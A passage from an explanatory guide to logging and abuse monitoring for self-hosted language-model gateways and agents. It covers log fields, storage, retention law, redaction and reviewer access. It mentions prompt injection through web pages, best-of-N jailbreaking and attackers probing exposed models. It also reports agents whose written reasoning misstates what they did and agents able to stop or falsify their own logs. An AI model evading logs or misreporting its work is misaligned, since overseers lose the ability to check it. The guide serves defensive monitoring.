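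This identity can still get lost when an agent uses a tool. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to other software. Voice&Data's *AI infrastructure opens new gateways to cloud compromise* reports that some gateways host MCP tools that run under the gateway's own cloud identity. If an agent deletes a customer record through such a tool, the database may log the deletion under the gateway's identity. An intruder who takes over the gateway could also use all of its tools' access. The operator can give each tool its own account with limited rights, and have the tool record the agent's session number with every action.

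Even a complete record identifies an account, not the person at the keyboard. A colleague may have used the account holder's unlocked laptop, someone may have stolen the login, or an agent may have followed instructions hidden in a web page. Before accusing anyone, a reviewer should check which device the request came from and how the user logged in.

### Signals that don't require reading prompts

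Once each request is tied to an account, software can compare the account's activity with its usual pattern without reading any messages, and this sometimes reveals more than the text would. IT Brew's *Cyberattackers taking inventory of exposed LLMs* (2026) describes unknown groups that asked models some 27,000 times how many states are in the United States. A classifier for harmful content would not flag that question, but researchers concluded from the repetition that someone was searching for open models.

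| Signal | Possible problem | Possible harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| Activity at hours when the account is normally idle | A stolen login, or an agent that has not stopped | A deadline or a scheduled job |
| A sudden rise in requests or tokens | Automated misuse, or an agent stuck in a loop | A new project |
| A login from a new country or network | A stolen login | A business trip or a VPN |
| Requests for unfamiliar or unavailable models | An outsider testing what the server offers | An application with the wrong settings |
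| Repeated failed logins | Someone guessing passwords or trying stolen keys | A script with an expired key |
| One address trying several types of AI server | An intruder exploring the network | The company's own security scan |
| More work on the inference server than the gateway's traffic explains | Someone bypassing the gateway | Maintenance or testing |

The hijacker in Clark's case asked for at least seven models by name, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that Ollama doesn't offer. An alert on requests for unavailable models could have caught this without anyone reading a prompt. Cohen and Fogel recommend alerts for placeholder keys such as "sk-test", which attackers try in case an operator never changed them. The gateway has no record of traffic that bypasses it, so the operator needs the inference server's own request counts or processor load to detect that traffic.

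A single signal is usually weak evidence. If 1% of the company's 2,000 employees work unusually late one night, an alert based on hours alone would flag 20 people for review, probably all harmless. A late login from a new country followed by 300 requests would be much rarer and more suspicious. But an employee who requests one phishing email at 11 in the morning, from the usual computer and with the usual model, looks the same in these records as a colleague who requests a newsletter.

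## Deciding what to log and where

An operator has to keep the text of each request in order to tell one for a phishing email from one for a newsletter, and neither vLLM nor Ollama keeps it by default.

### What vLLM and Ollama record by default

vLLM's standard access log has a line for each connection, with the caller's address, the path and a status code. What request logging adds, once an operator turns it on, depends on the log level, according to vLLM's documentation. At the INFO level, vLLM writes a request ID, the settings and the name of any LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes how a model behaves. The prompt appears only at the more detailed DEBUG level. Answers require another option, also off by default, and an older version of vLLM's documentation adds that this option works only if request logging is on.

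An upgrade can change what a server logs. In a forum thread, *Vllm 0.16.0 version log changes*, an operator reported that after an upgrade the log showed the model's answers but not the prompts. A reply, apparently from the forum's help bot, said that vLLM has logged prompts only at DEBUG level since version 0.11.2. The operator had already tried to set that level with VLLM_LOG_LEVEL, but the documented name is VLLM_LOGGING_LEVEL, which may be why the prompts were missing.

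According to Splunk, a company that sells log-analysis software, recent versions of Ollama deliberately don't log prompts or answers, for privacy and security reasons. Ollama still keeps an access log with the caller's address, the path, the status code and the duration.

Ollama's *Troubleshooting* presents the server log only as a way to diagnose faults. The log is stored in a file in the user's home folder on a Mac, in the system journal on most Linux machines, and in the container's output in Docker. Deleting a Docker container normally deletes its output too, so a routine update could erase the log by replacing the container.

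### Why speed and error metrics don't reveal abuse

Many operators already have dashboards for their model servers. vLLM's *Production Metrics* lists the metrics vLLM supplies for them, such as the number of requests running and waiting, tokens processed, response times and cache use. These metrics include the model's name but not the user's, and they contain none of the text of prompts or responses. vLLM therefore counts a request that returns working ransomware code as successful, like any other completed request.

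Splunk tried to work around the lack of text with a rule that uses response time to detect jailbreak attempts. The rule raises an alert when one address makes more than 170 requests in ten minutes that each take over 30 seconds. Splunk developed it on traffic from an attack-testing tool, where slow responses marked the attacks, but Splunk acknowledges that timing varies with the model and hardware. Summarizing a long report can also take 30 seconds, and answering a short harmful question may take only two. The rule would work even less well behind a gateway, because all requests reach the inference server from the gateway's address.

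### Comparing the logging points

An operator can log at the gateway, on the inference server or in the agent software. The systems that an agent's tools act on, such as databases and mail servers, often have their own logs.

| Logging point | What it can record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | The identity of the user and agent, the full request and answer, and the tool calls that the model asks for | Requests that bypass it, approvals that users give inside the agent software, and tool results that never go back to the model |
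| Inference server | Every request that reaches the model, the exact tokens, and which weights were loaded | The user and the session, unless the gateway passes them on |
| Agent software | Tool calls, raw results, document searches, approvals, and links between agents | Requests from other programs, and everything that happens while its logging is off |
| Databases, file servers and mail servers | What actually changed or left the company | Why it happened, and often which employee started the agent |

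The gateway is the best place for the main record because every permitted request passes through it and the operator controls it. Burgonet's *Audit log* shows an example of such a record from a gateway in front of Ollama. Each exchange produces three lines with the same ID. The first identifies the user and the path to the model, the second contains the request and the third the response.

Gateways don't necessarily log text by default either. GitLab, a platform for software development, lets customers run their own AI gateway and models. According to GitLab's *Logs for self-hosted models*, its main log file for AI text stays empty until an administrator turns on data collection. Chat and code generation then go into that file, while code completion goes into the gateway's own logs. An investigator therefore has to search both.

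GitLab also lists the authorization header, which carries the user's access token, among the headers its gateway logs. An operator should remove or mask such tokens before writing the log, because anyone who can read the log could use them.

A gateway's record of an agent's activity is incomplete even when every request passes through it. If a tool returns 10,000 lines and the agent program shortens them to 50 before it calls the model again, the gateway receives only the 50. If the program crashes after deleting a file, the gateway has a record of the model's instruction but not of the result. The agent software can log what the gateway misses in both cases. But an employee could write a script that calls the model without any agent software, and then only the gateway and the inference server would have a record.

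### Joining identity, content and agent steps

AWS spreads the information about one agent session over several services. According to AWS's *Observability and monitoring*, CloudTrail records API calls and who made them, while Bedrock's agent traces and model invocation logs cover the agent's steps, tool calls and document searches. AWS's *Accelerating agentic AI innovation with Unified Operations* advises customers to set up CloudTrail, Bedrock's trace logging and the X-Ray tracing service before putting an agent into production.

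Suppose an agent at the company of 2,000 deletes 400 customer records. The identity log shows which employee started the session, and on its own it might make that employee a suspect. The content log shows that the employee asked the agent to remove duplicate customers, which looks harmless. The log of the agent's steps shows that it compared only surnames, so it treated every customer called Smith as the same person. Together, the logs show an ordinary error, and the company can restore the records and fix the agent's instructions without accusing anyone.

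Combining logs like these requires an ID that appears in all of them. AWS recommends a fixed format for log entries that includes a trace ID. Dynamo, NVIDIA's software for coordinating inference servers, copies the request ID from an incoming request into its own traces and log entries. GitLab's ID appears in the logs of its platform and gateway but not in those of the model provider. A self-hosting operator's model provider is its own inference server, so the operator has to make sure the ID reaches that server's logs. vLLM can return a request ID with each response, but this option is also off by default.

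Timestamps are a poor substitute. If the company's 50,000 daily requests all arrived within an eight-hour working day, there would be about 1.7 every second. Many take several seconds to answer, so any timestamp would match several requests.

### A full record, field by field

The table lists what a reviewer may need to reconstruct a session. The system prompt contains the standing instructions that an application sends to the model before the user's input.

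| Field | What to store | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| User | The employee, the agent or application, and the device | The reviewer needs to know whom to ask and which account to suspend. |
| Session | A session number, a request ID, and a link to any parent session | Steps that look harmless one by one may form an attack. |
| Time | The start and end of each event, from synchronised clocks | The order can show whether an agent read a suspicious web page before or after it acted. |
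| Model version and settings | A hash of the weights, any adapter, and settings such as temperature and seed | The operator can rerun a request, or find every session that used a faulty version. |
| System prompt | The full text once, then its hash in each entry | The agent may have followed bad standing instructions that the user never saw. |
| Input | The user's words, marked separately from text that the application added | A reviewer could otherwise blame the user for words from a template. |
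| Output | Everything the model produced, including answers that a filter blocked | A refusal and a working piece of malware call for different responses. |
| Retrieved documents | The ID, the version and the passages that the model received | Someone may edit the document later, and it may have contained hidden instructions. |
| Tool calls | The tool's name, its full arguments, the raw result and any error | A wrong letter in an email address shows up only in the arguments. |
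| Approvals | Who approved the action, what the screen showed, and how long the person took | Approval of a 300-line command after one second suggests that nobody read it. |
| Detector scores | Every score, with the detector's version and threshold, even for unflagged requests | The operator can work out what a different threshold would have flagged. |

A model's name is not enough to identify its version. vLLM serves a model under whatever names the operator chooses, so an administrator could replace the weights and keep the old name. A hash of the weights changes whenever the weights do. Reusing a logged seed, the number that controls the random choices in generating text, makes it more likely, though not certain, that the model will give the same answer again.

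This record contains a lot of personal and confidential text, so the operator has to decide what to redact and how long to keep the rest. The operator can store different fields in different places and keep them for different lengths of time.

### OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI

OpenTelemetry is an open-source standard for recording what software does. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start time, an end time and named attributes. A span can link to the operation that caused it. When a coding agent handles a request, one span covers the whole run, and each model call and tool use has its own span below it. Its conventions for generative AI standardize attribute names, so one search can cover records from different programs.

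OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires every model call to record the type of operation and the provider. It also calls for a conversation ID where one is available, and recommends attributes such as token counts, temperature and the reason the model stopped. Prompts, answers, system prompts, retrieved documents, tool arguments and tool results are optional, though they are nearly everything a reviewer would want to read. By default, programs should not record instructions, inputs or outputs, which OpenTelemetry considers sensitive and often large.

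The coding assistant VS Code Copilot follows this default. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* shows Copilot recording model names, token counts and durations, and adding full prompts, tool arguments and tool results once the user changes a setting. The default suits an engineer who wants to know why an answer took 45 seconds. But an operator could install OpenTelemetry, see a dashboard full of agent sessions and discover only after an incident that none of them includes the users' prompts.

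Greptime (2026), a database company, shows that developers can turn on logging with one line of code in programs that use OpenAI's Python library, which can also connect to vLLM. They have to turn on logging of prompts and answers separately.

For production systems where volume or sensitivity is a concern, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text separately and putting only a reference to it in the span. This suits abuse monitoring well because engineers can search timings and errors without being able to read anyone's prompts, and a reviewer with the right permission can follow the reference from a flagged request to its text.

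The conventions leave some gaps for the operator to fill. The attributes listed for a model call don't include the user, so the operator has to add that. The recommended minimum for a retrieved document is an ID and a relevance score, which would not show what the document contained when it was retrieved. Automatic recording may also miss tools that an application runs with its own code, and in that case its developers have to add those spans by hand. Detector scores, however, can go in an existing standard event for evaluation results.

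The conventions are also still changing. OpenTelemetry's notice *Moved* says that they now have their own repository, and Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026) dates the move to June 2026. The conventions still have the status "Development", and the new repository had no official release as of 21 August.

OpenTelemetry asks older recording software to keep using the field names from version 1.36.0 or earlier unless someone opts in to newer ones. Two applications at the same company could therefore record the same fact under different names. A detector that looks for only one of the names would miss the other application's records without producing an error. The operator can prevent this by translating all field names into a single set as records arrive and storing the version with each record.

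### Reasoning text and activations

Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Hosted services often give customers only a summary of this text, or none of it. A self-hosting operator can keep all of it, because its own inference server generates every token. The operator should capture the reasoning as the model produces it, since chat applications may hide it and agent software may leave it out of later requests. Wang notes that OpenTelemetry's agent spans don't expose a model's private reasoning, so they can't be used to capture it.

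Reasoning text can help a reviewer tell misbehaviour from error, and OpenAI's misalignment monitoring also uses it. For example, an agent might email a customer list to an outside address when the user asked for an internal copy. If its reasoning includes a plan to send the list there, the reviewer can rule out a typing error.

The text may still be wrong or incomplete, because a model can write a plausible explanation that doesn't match what it did. *SCARVA* (Barsch, Nogueira and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that had to decide whether a known flaw in a software library made a particular application vulnerable. The system recorded every tool call, file access and web request separately from the agent's own report. Another model then checked each claim in the report against that record.

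Some agents cited outside evidence that the system had never recorded them retrieving, though an agent may have remembered a real source from its training instead of inventing one. Others claimed to demonstrate an attack but only imitated its result. The best checking model agreed with human annotators on 94% of the claims it checked. The test covered 54 cases in one specialised field and compared agents' actions with their conclusions rather than their full reasoning. But Barsch and colleagues make the same objection to reasoning traces in an earlier benchmark, where the agent narrated its own steps and nobody checked them against what it did.

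A reviewer should treat reasoning text as a lead and check it against the tool records. If the text describes a plan to hide a deleted file, the reviewer has good reason to look for the deletion. The agent may still have deleted a file even if no such plan appears, since the model may not have written down what led to its action.

The operator can also record activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes each token. Customers of hosted models normally have no access to these. Researchers can train small classifiers on activations to look for signs that don't appear in the text, but storing activations takes far more space than storing text. In a hypothetical model with 5,000 activations per token in each layer, at 2 bytes each, a single layer produces 10,000 bytes per token, compared with about 4 bytes for the token's text.

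Most operators don't need to store activations. If they log the exact tokens and keep the same weights, they can recompute the activations later, with only small numerical differences. Customers of a hosted service can't do this, and if the provider retires the model, they can't even repeat the request. An operator that deletes old weights after an upgrade can't recompute the activations either, so it should keep each version of the weights for at least as long as the logs that refer to it.

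### How much storage the log needs

In English, a token averages about four characters, or four bytes of plain text. Suppose each of the company's 30,000 daily chat requests uses 5,000 tokens, including the prompt and the answer.

30,000 × 5,000 × 4 bytes = 0.6 GB a day

Agents produce more text because each request includes the session so far. If the 20,000 daily steps average 50,000 tokens each, logging every request in full takes much more space than logging the chats.

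20,000 × 50,000 × 4 bytes = 4 GB a day

Most of the text in full request logs is repeated. The first message in a 40-step session, for example, appears in all 40 requests. If the operator logs only the new text at each step, it stores each session once. For 500 sessions a day that end at 100,000 tokens each, this comes to 50 million tokens a day, much less than logging every request in full.

500 × 100,000 × 4 bytes = 0.2 GB a day

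The difference grows with the length of the session. If each of *n* steps adds the same amount of text, *a*, full logging stores *a* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 and logging only new text stores *a* × *n*. Full logging therefore takes (*n* + 1)/2 times as much space, which is about 20 times as much for 40 steps and about 200 times as much for 400.

Logging only the new text in each request can mislead reviewers, because some agent programs shorten or rewrite earlier parts of a long session to make room. A reviewer who reassembles the logged text might see, for example, a warning that was no longer in the model's context. To avoid this, the gateway can compare each request with the previous one. If the earlier text is unchanged, it stores the addition and a hash of the whole request; otherwise, it stores the full request.

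With this method, chats and agents together take about 0.8 GB a day, or roughly 290 GB a year. Even full logging, at 4.6 GB a day, comes to about 1.7 TB a year, which fits on one ordinary hard disk. The other fields would add only 0.1 GB a day, assuming 2,000 bytes for each of the 50,000 requests. Images, text in scripts that need more bytes per character, search indexes and backup copies can multiply these figures. By comparison, one layer of activations from the hypothetical model would take 1.5 TB a day for the chats alone.

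For a company of this size, the price of disks is therefore a weak reason not to log text. The risk of a leak and the time it takes to protect and search the log are stronger reasons.

### Protecting the log from people and agents

Intruders and employees who abuse the model both have a reason to alter the logs to hide what they did. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists insiders with privileged access to logs among the possible attackers, and separation of duties among the defences. At the company of 2,000, this could mean that administrators of the model servers cannot delete logs, and administrators of the log storage cannot control the models.

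Tamper-evident storage makes changes detectable. One method is a hash chain, in which each entry includes a hash of the previous entry. If someone edits entry 500, its hash no longer matches the one in entry 501. A person with full control of the log could recalculate all the later hashes, so the operator should send the latest hash to a separate system every few minutes. Those copies also make it detectable if someone cuts off the end of the log, which would otherwise leave a shorter but valid chain.

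Write-once storage prevents changes for a set period. For logs that an organisation must keep for legal reasons, AWS recommends its S3 storage service with Object Lock in Compliance mode. In this mode, nobody can overwrite or delete a stored version before a set date. An operator with its own hardware needs a storage system with a similar mode, preferably on a separate machine. Data logged by mistake, such as a password that someone pasted into a prompt, can't be deleted early either, which is one reason AWS advises redacting personal data before writing it.

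Neither method shows that an entry was true when a program wrote it, so it also matters which program writes the log. An agent that can run commands on a developer's computer may be able to change the agent software's settings, stop its logging or write false entries. In VS Code Copilot, for example, ordinary settings control whether text is captured and where it is sent. An agent might also damage a log without a harmful goal, such as by deleting a folder of old traces after a user tells it to free up disk space.

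The gateway should therefore write the main record to a machine on which no agent has an account. Agent software can send its own entries there through a connection that lets it add records but not read, change or delete them. Each entry should identify the program that sent it, so that an agent can't pass off its own entries as the gateway's. The operator can then compare the two sets of entries. If the gateway recorded 40 model calls for a session and the agent recorded 37, someone should find out why three are missing.

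Agents should not be able to read the log freely either. An agent that helps engineers search for faults could come across other employees' prompts, or instructions that an attacker put in a prompt for an agent to read later. Natanzi and Tang include monitoring logs among the data that attackers may poison.

The operator also has to decide what the gateway does when it can't reach the log storage. If it continues without a record, an intruder could hide an attack by first filling the log's disk. If it stops all traffic, a storage fault cuts off chat for 2,000 people. The company could pause agents that can delete files or send messages, and let chat continue while the gateway saves entries on its own disk. Even with full logging and all traffic packed into eight hours, the entries take up about 0.6 GB an hour, so the gateway could hold a whole day's entries until someone fixes the fault.

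## How long to keep logs and who may read them

A year of text logs for the company of 2,000 fits on one disk, so storage costs won't make anyone delete them, but their contents might. Staff paste in contracts, source code, customers' names and sometimes passwords, and some ask about their own health. A thief or curious administrator who got hold of the logs could read a year of this.

Immediately deleting the text removes that danger, but it also removes evidence of abuse that is visible only across many requests. Suppose an employee sends one mildly suspicious request every 12 days, and a detector needs four of them to recognise a pattern. A 30-day log never holds more than three of these requests, while a 90-day log holds seven or eight.

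OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed publicly over this trade-off in 2026. Both now offer designs in which the customer stores the text and the provider's software searches it.

### The 2026 dispute over zero data retention

By default, OpenAI keeps API customers' prompts and answers in abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days. Customers can apply for zero data retention, which keeps their text out of those logs. An approved customer becomes responsible for making sure its users follow OpenAI's rules.

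Anthropic also offers zero retention, with exceptions. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists features that still store text, such as batch processing, which keeps it for 29 days. The API doesn't block these features, so a developer can store company data with Anthropic without realising it. Anthropic may also keep a session's text for up to two years if its automated systems flag the session.

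On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of retention for its most capable models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, even for customers with zero retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that this is because some attacks become visible only when software compares many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one works. Customers could turn on retention for a single workspace and keep zero retention everywhere else. If retention was off, their requests to Fable 5 returned an error.

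Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes why customers in regulated industries objected. A bank that lets another company store sensitive data has to notify its own clients and change its contracts. Many customers also work under rules about who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports, so they wanted their own cleared staff to do any review.

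Many businesses declined to use Fable 5, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs reasoning tests for AI models, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because that would have exposed its private questions. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an August risk report in which Anthropic called its data-logging requirement essential for detecting sophisticated attacks but likely to be unpopular, and a risk to its business if competitors did not adopt a similar one.

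OpenAI did not follow Anthropic. It agreed that checking each request separately misses some serious risks, but disagreed about who should hold the text. On 19 August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, a system for finding patterns across requests without giving OpenAI's staff access to the text.

Bloomberg reported the next day that Anthropic was working on a similar system. Anthropic announced it in September as Enterprise Frontier Safeguards and opened a public beta on 23 November.

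Anthropic's *Covered Models* says that, in the meantime, eligible customers could use the Fable models with zero retention for their own internal applications. Anthropic's real-time classifiers still checked this traffic. But Anthropic stored no text from these customers, so for a few months it could not search their traffic for attacks spread over many requests, the safeguard it had called essential.

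### How each design divides control

With Private Safety Processing, a zero-retention customer keeps its prompts and answers in encrypted storage that it controls. OpenAI's automated systems analyse related requests together. If the systems find a risk, the customer receives a full alert, while OpenAI receives only a category and a severity, which it can use to decide whether to restrict the customer. The customer investigates with its own records and can send OpenAI some of the text, for example to appeal.

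Enterprise Frontier Safeguards still keeps data for 30 days, but in the customer's own cloud account and under the customer's encryption keys. Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, reports that the cloud company runs Anthropic's software, which does occasional 15-minute scans of the stored data. When the software finds a possible problem, it creates what Anthropic calls a Safety Case. Abdullahi, in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, says a Safety Case contains a category of harm, a status and the ID numbers of the flagged transcripts. Anthropic also gets an alert but cannot open the transcripts.

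| Arrangement | Who stores the text | Who holds the keys | Whose software searches the text | Who may read flagged text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's default | OpenAI, for up to 30 days | OpenAI | OpenAI's | OpenAI's staff |
| Zero retention with Private Safety Processing | The customer | The customer | OpenAI's | The customer's staff |
| Anthropic's June rule | Anthropic or the cloud company, for 30 days | Anthropic or the cloud company, though eligible customers can add their own keys | Anthropic's or the cloud company's | A small group of approved reviewers |
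| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer, for 30 days | The customer | Anthropic's, run by the cloud company | The customer's staff |

Accounts differ on how the customer's staff read flagged text under Anthropic's design. Abdullahi reports that the customer's security team reviews the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. But Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) cites documentation saying the records are stored in a protected format that the customer's staff can't read directly. If so, the customer owns an encrypted file that only Anthropic's software can use, and the customer needs a second, readable log to find out what a flagged transcript contained.

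Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), argues that zero retention shifts investigative work to the customer without reducing it. He also notes that no system can detect behaviour over time unless it retains some earlier information.

### What is in service now

OpenAI began rolling out Private Safety Processing in September, according to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT. OpenAI had promised a technical white paper for the same month, and its documentation now refers customers to an appendix of that paper. On 25 November, OpenAI announced a closed test of Private Inference, which is meant to hide a customer's text from OpenAI even while the model is processing it.

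OpenAI's documentation gives the company more discretion than the August announcement might suggest. OpenAI reserves the right to make a model ineligible for zero retention for particular customers after notifying them in writing. This can take two forms.

- **Private Retention:** OpenAI keeps the text in encrypted logs on servers it manages, and people don't review the text unless the law requires it.
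- **Safety Retention:** OpenAI may keep text that its classifiers flag, and its staff may read it. OpenAI can impose this if it is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is open to eligible customers who use Claude through Anthropic's own platform, Amazon or Google. Support for Microsoft's cloud will follow. Exame reports that on Anthropic's platform it covers ordinary requests through the Messages API but not uploaded files, batch results or sessions of Claude Managed Agents, which Anthropic hosts. A company that moves its agents to that service could therefore lose the protection, much as OpenAI's customers can lose misalignment monitoring by choosing a different API.

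### Software that reads what employees cannot

Both companies say that their staff can't see a customer's text. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* argues that their systems still can, because the provider's software has to unlock and read the text to scan it, wherever the customer stores it. When the companies announced the designs, neither had published an independent audit or the exact criteria for raising an alert, so a customer could hold the keys without knowing what the software was looking for.

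Confidential computing offers a partial answer by running a program in an isolated area of a processor, called a trusted execution environment, that the machine's owner can't look into. The processor hashes the program and signs the hash, a step called attestation. Customers can compare this hash with the hash of a version they or an auditor have inspected. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* describes this method as a way to show that only the correct code has access to the data.

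How well the method works depends on how it is implemented. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes an audit of Meta's system that found 28 issues, eight of which could have let attackers bypass the privacy guarantees. One lesson was never to trust data that the hash doesn't cover. For example, if a program reads its settings from a separate file, someone could edit that file to change the program's behaviour, and the hash would still match.

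A matching hash also doesn't show that the program's judgments are good. A detector that flags half of a hospital's harmless questions about poisons would pass the same check. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads OpenAI's team for this kind of infrastructure, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining difficulties. Each update changes the hash, so someone has to inspect the new version.

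Employees of a self-hosting operator can't read the detector's code as the operator can. Much like the banks that objected to Anthropic's rule, they have their text stored by someone else who promises to read it only when necessary. The operator can make that promise more credible by letting an employee representative or an outside auditor inspect the detector's rules and the records of who has read what.

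In a self-hosted deployment, one organisation holds all four roles in the table. The operator has to divide them between departments, because encryption doesn't protect the log from an administrator who holds all four.

### How long the EU's AI Act requires logs

The AI Act's rules on logs apply to high-risk systems. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and monitor how the system performs in use. Article 19 requires the organisation that develops a system, or puts its own name on it, to keep the logs under its control for an appropriate period of at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly on data protection, says otherwise. Article 26 requires the same of an organisation that uses the system.

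The postponement to 2 December 2027 also covers these duties. For AI that is part of certain regulated products, such as machinery or medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. Older guidance often still gives 2 August 2026, the original date for stand-alone systems.

Suppose the personnel department at the company of 2,000 uses the chat assistant's open-weight model to build a high-risk tool that ranks job applicants. The company would probably have both sets of duties, because it built the tool and uses it. A single 30-day limit for the whole gateway would delete the hiring tool's logs five months too early.

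The Act doesn't list every field a log must contain, except for certain biometric systems, and it doesn't expressly require the full text of every prompt. An operator could therefore argue that recording the applicant's file number, the model version, the score and the time is enough. For a hiring tool, keeping the text for the full six months is safer, because a rejected applicant may complain months later, and without the text nobody could check what the model had based its score on.

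### Privacy law and monitoring employees

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies and favours shorter retention, though it sets no fixed period. An organisation may keep personal data only as long as it needs it for a stated purpose, and may collect only what that purpose requires. Possible future use is a poor justification for keeping prompts for five years. An operator should write down a reason for each retention period before it starts logging.

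Employers can rarely rely on employees' consent to monitoring, because few employees feel free to refuse. They more often rely on their legitimate interest in security, which they have to weigh against employees' privacy. Systematic monitoring will usually require a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks and how the employer will reduce them. Employees can ask for a copy of the personal data their employer holds about them, which can include log entries.

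The purpose a company states for its logs limits how it may use them later. If a company tells its staff that it logs prompts to detect abuse, a manager should not search those prompts to find out who relies on the model too much. Such searches could also make monitoring less effective, since employees who fear them may switch to a chatbot on their own phones, where the company keeps no logs.

In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights considered the case of an engineer whose company had dismissed him after recording his messages on a chat account it had asked him to open for work. Some of the messages were to his fiancée and his brother, although he knew that the company banned private use. The court still found that Romania had failed to protect his privacy, partly because the Romanian courts hadn't established whether the employer had told him in advance that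 it might monitor his messages, or whether a less intrusive method would have been enough.

Even if an operator bans private use, it should therefore tell staff before monitoring starts what the gateway records, what the software looks for, when a person may read the text and how long the company keeps it. Article 26 of the AI Act will also require employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Some countries require more than notice. In Germany, a company with a works council generally needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor employees' behaviour. A company with staff in several countries may need different monitoring settings for each.

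### What redaction protects and what it destroys

Redaction replaces sensitive parts of a text with a label. Software can do this either before it writes a log entry, so the original never reaches the log, or when someone opens the entry.

OpenAI trained Privacy Filter for redaction by adapting a language model to label each token instead of writing text. The labels cover names, contact details, addresses, private dates, account numbers and secrets such as passwords and API keys. Patel, in *OpenAI’s New Privacy Filter*, dates its release to 22 April 2026 and describes its use on documents, logs and datasets. An operator should run any such filter on its own servers, so that no text leaves them before redaction.

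No redaction filter catches everything. Suppose 5% of the company's 50,000 daily requests contain personal data or a secret, and the filter correctly redacts 95% of those. The log would gain 125 unredacted requests a day, or 3,750 in 30 days. Redaction reduces the damage from a leak, but the log still needs encryption.

Redacting logs can also destroy evidence. In the earlier example of the emailed customer list, the agent might have mistyped a supplier's address. If the log replaces both the supplier's address and the one the agent used with the label "email address", a reviewer can't tell whether they match.

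A better method replaces each value with its own label, so that the same address appears as "email 17" wherever it occurs. The reviewer can then see that the agent sent a file to an address it had read in a web page, without seeing the address. But a supplier's real address and a misspelled version of it would get unrelated labels, such as "email 17" and "email 42", so a typing error would look like a message to a stranger, which is more serious.

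Reviewers seldom need passwords and API keys, and a thief could use them, so the gateway should remove them before it writes a log entry. In their place it can store a keyed hash, which is a code computed from the value and a secret number. If an agent leaks a key, the security team can compute the same code for each of the company's keys to find the one to replace. An ordinary hash, which uses no secret number, is less safe for short or predictable values such as phone numbers, because a thief could hash every possible number and look for matches.

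Names, addresses and other personal details should usually stay in the encrypted text. The review software can hide them by default and reveal one when the reviewer gives a reason. This protects privacy in most cases and preserves the evidence for the few that depend on exact spelling.

### Encrypting the log and deleting it for good

Ordinary disk encryption protects the logs if someone steals the disk, but not if an intruder takes over the running server, which decrypts the data for any program with the right permissions. To limit that damage, the gateway can use public-key encryption, in which one key encrypts data and a different key decrypts it. The gateway holds only the encryption key, while a separate server run by another team holds the decryption key. An intruder who exploits a flaw in the gateway could then read new requests as they pass through, but not the old ones in the log.

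The same method makes deletion more reliable. A company that deletes chats after 30 days but keeps each backup for 90 may still have copies for up to 120 days. Write-once storage rules out early deletion. In both cases, the operator can destroy the key that unlocks the text, which makes every copy unreadable, including those in backups.

To erase only part of the log by destroying keys, the operator needs many keys. The key server could create a new pair for each employee every day and destroy the unlocking key after 30 days. With 2,000 employees, it would hold at most 60,000 unlocking keys at a time, which take up less than 2 MB at 32 bytes each. The key server needs its own backup, because losing the keys by accident would erase the log. Keys in the backup have to be deleted on the same schedule.

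An operator may have to stop deleting relevant records if a court orders it to or if it expects a lawsuit or an official investigation. In *The New York Times*' copyright suit against OpenAI, a court ordered the company to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. OpenAI said that zero-retention customers were unaffected because it never had their data. An operator that uses separate keys for different employees and dates can keep the keys to the relevant records and let the rest expire.

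### Access to flagged cases only

Anthropic's rules for text kept under its 30-day policy are a useful model for operators. By default, none of its staff can read the conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can gain access through a controlled route, for example after an automated system flags something. Every access is recorded in a tamper-proof log that the reviewers can't suppress.

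At the company of 2,000, the procedure could work as follows.

1. A detector opens a case with a category, a score and a session number, but no text. If the detector is a language model, it shouldn't write a free summary into the alert, because the summary could repeat a secret to everyone who receives alerts.
2. A reviewer opens the case. The key server decrypts the flagged session and displays it, without giving the reviewer the key. The reviewer sees the whole session, since a single request is easy to misjudge.
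3. To read the employee's other sessions, the reviewer writes down a reason, and a second person approves it. The approval expires after a few days.
4. The key server records who read which session, when and for which case. Nobody can decrypt text without the key server, so nobody can read it without leaving a record.
5. Someone outside the review team, such as the company's data protection officer, checks these records every month. A reviewer who opened sessions from employees in no current case should have to explain why.

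Nobody should review their own requests or their manager's. If a detector flags a chat from the legal department, the case should go to a lawyer with clearance for privileged material, as the banks wanted for their own data. Messages from employee representatives and reports of wrongdoing should also go to someone other than the usual reviewer, who could pass them to the people they concern.

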